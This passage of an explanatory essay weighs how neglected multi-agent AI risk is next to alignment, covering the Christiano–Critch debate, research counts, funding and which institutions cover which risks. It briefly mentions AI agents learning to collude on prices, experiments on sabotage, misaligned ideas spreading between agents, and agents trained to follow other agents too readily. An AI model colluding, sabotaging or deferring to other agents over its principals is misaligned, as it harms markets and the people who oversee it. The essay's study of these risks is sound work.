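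They also disagreed about how far companies or countries that keep caring about people would fall behind their competitors. Christiano thought the gap would be tiny. He estimated that an investor who saves 95% of their income in an economy that saves 99% would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third.) Critch answered that growth-seeking groups could spread in other ways, because the easiest way to keep up with them is to copy them or invest in them. He added that production-minded parts of rival countries might then cooperate better with each other than the countries do. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese one, since a company that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them, and Critch did not give a convincing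 example.

Christiano is right that the story involves misaligned AI in the ordinary sense. But the board meetings show how competition can produce misalignment that nobody wanted, even if engineers know how to prevent it. Rohin Shah, summarising the debate for an alignment newsletter, judged that the story would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either failure. He slightly favoured alignment for technical researchers, but thought a person's interest in one subject or the other usually mattered more.

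The neglectedness test helps explain how both sides could be partly right. Shulman, who expected governments to step in before companies destroyed the conditions for human life, thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment failures account for 80% of the danger and bargaining failures for 20%. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on bargaining, and that the two problems are equally tractable. One more person does 2.5 times as much good working on bargaining as on alignment, even though bargaining is the smaller problem. But if older research on bargaining adds the equivalent of another 400 people, the same person does twice as much good working on alignment. Critch's argument therefore depends on how much of the older research transfers, as well as on how much companies will spend.

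### Could aligned AI do the research instead?

Shulman and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, suggested that aligned AI systems could do much of the work on cooperation themselves, since people could ask them to design more cooperative successors. Kosoy added that an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it assigned even a small probability to others doing the same. She thought this might mean that solving alignment would also solve cooperation, but wanted more research before relying on it.

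The prospect of AI automating research is a strong reason to put off work that will be much easier later. Leaders of some large AI companies have given dates between 2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). A theorem about bargaining that takes a person three years might then take an AI system an afternoon.

But research can inform a decision only if it is done first. Two countries may give AI systems control of their weapons before anyone has asked those systems to study cooperation. Another participant in the 2021 debate pointed out that leaders would need good tests to know whether their systems could handle such a conflict, and those tests might exist only if people had already done the research. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing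 AI. That is a reason to work on treaties and safety agreements now, even if AI later does the theoretical research.

Martín Soto, who has called for more experiments on groups of agents, gave a 65% chance that sufficiently intelligent, aligned AI systems would not automatically solve catastrophic conflict. He thought early work could set the right incentives or supply mechanisms that the systems could not create for themselves. If work on cooperation is useful only in that 65% of cases, its value falls by about a third. In the example above, bargaining's advantage without any older research would shrink from 2.5 to about 1.6. Soto's figure is a personal judgement, but if it is roughly right, the possibility that AI systems will solve conflict themselves may matter little to the choice between problems, and a mistake about how much old knowledge transfers could matter far more.

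### What companies and governments have done

Critch was right that companies would publish much more about alignment than about interactions between agents, at least at first. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into one category. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 were about understanding the inner workings of models, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety.

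The zero understates the companies' interest. The search missed some papers whose first author worked elsewhere or whose titles lacked certain keywords. For example, it missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar behaviour in groups of agents. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and senior figures from Anthropic and DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

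Delaney and colleagues also asked whether companies would have reasons to do more. Blame is harder to assign when several companies' systems cause an accident together than when one company's system does, which weakens the threat to a company's reputation and makes the problem harder to regulate. Joint tests could also be difficult, because rivals guard their secrets and may worry about competition law. On the other hand, customers want agents that work well together. Delaney and colleagues concluded that research on multi-agent safety might progress slowly without help from governments, charities or universities.

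Critch had expected commercial demand to matter more for some kinds of multi-agent research than for others. The table shows four of the ten research areas he scored in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* in November 2020. A neglect score of 10 means extremely neglected, and Critch described all the scores as subjective.

| Research area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Helpfulness against extinction |
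|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training several agents together | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding how models work | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Critch gave multi-agent training a low score for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most useful projects would teach agents from different developers to cooperate even when they had reasons to compete. His forecast looks sound so far. Anderson reports that leading companies now train agents to work under another agent's direction, which helps with large tasks. But this training may also make agents too ready to follow a group, and it does little to help agents with rival owners cooperate. Counting all of it as multi-agent safety work would make the field look more crowded than it is.

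Since 2024, companies and other researchers have also published more on the risks. Anthropic's 2026 experiments on resource use, price-fixing and sabotage would clearly have counted as multi-agent safety in the review by Delaney and colleagues. Anderson lists several other new papers. In one, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. In another, Weckbecker and colleagues studied a subtler form of spread that would be much harder to filter out. Arb Research's 2025 review of the field added a top-level category for researchers who treat interactions between agents as their main subject.

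Companies have added few such tests to their routine safety checks. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. They were Vending-Bench Arena and a set of basic tests in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5. A company could therefore still release a model without publishing any evidence of how it behaves among other agents.

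Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are rough. One from 2025 counted about 600 people working full-time on technical safety and 500 on other safety work. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people, "in some sense", worked on improving the behaviour of models through training alone, which would leave few people for other technical work if both estimates used the same definition. Neither estimate shows how many people study interactions between agents. Arb Research also estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compared.

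Grants are easier to find than to compare. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with $15 million from a philanthropic fund. Delaney and colleagues describe a £59 million investment by ARIA, a British government agency, in AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, another area where companies had done little. ARIA has since announced Scaling Trust, a £50 million programme to help AI agents coordinate and negotiate securely. If the full £50 million went on research jobs costing £200,000 a year, it would pay for 250 years of work, more than twice the direct effort in the example with *D* = 100.

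Governments are also beginning to write guidance. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and Australia's industry department has published a report on multi-agent systems. Guidance costs much less than research or enforcement, so neither document is good evidence that a government has made the problem a priority.

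These counts may all understate how much economists have done, because economists often publish on pricing software without calling it AI safety, as with Calvano's simulations and the study of German petrol stations. In 2025 Hadfield and Koh brought together much of the research on how AI agents might change markets.

### Who is already responsible?

80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people would solve a problem anyway. For multi-agent risk, the answer depends on where the agents interact.

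| Problem | Who already works on it | What they mostly leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trading programs that set each other off | Exchanges and financial regulators | Agents that deal with each other outside an exchange |
| Price-fixing | Competition authorities | Programs that separately learn to keep prices high |
| Arms races between states | Diplomats, inspectors and arms control experts | Trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to inspect |
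| Banks that fail together | Central banks | Copies of one model that fail together in several industries |
| Threats and promises between AI systems | A small number of AI researchers | Almost all practical safeguards |

Financial markets are probably the least neglected case. An extra AI safety researcher is unlikely to improve circuit breakers as much as someone who already works on them. Competition authorities also have plenty of experts, but many authorities may need new powers before they can act against software that colludes without an agreement. More research would help them design tests, but another proof that such collusion is possible would add little.

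Arms control experts know a great deal about inspections, cheating and why treaties collapse, but they lack experience with a technology that is stored in files and spread through the civilian economy. AI researchers understand the technology but know much less about arms control. The number of people who understand both subjects well is probably a better measure of neglect than the size of either group.

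The clearest gaps are between institutions. If copies of one model failed at the same time in hospitals, banks and power companies, a separate regulator would examine each industry, and perhaps none would be responsible for the shared model. American financial regulation had a similar gap before 2008. Agents from rival companies that meet on the open internet are in a similar position, because no exchange records what they do or can stop them all.

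Nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with threats between AI systems either. A defence ministry might test whether its own system makes sensible threats, but it can't easily test that system against a rival's. Game theorists have studied threats and commitments since the Cold War, so some of the theory exists. Turning it into safeguards would require people who know how current models behave, and governments willing to let them run the tests.

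People who connect the old fields with the new one could be unusually valuable. In the example with *D* = 100 and *P* = 10,000, raising the share of old work that transfers from 1% to 2% adds as much as another 100 years of direct work. An arms control inspector who spent a year with chip designers, or a competition economist who taught an AI company how cartels hide, might achieve more than someone new to both subjects.
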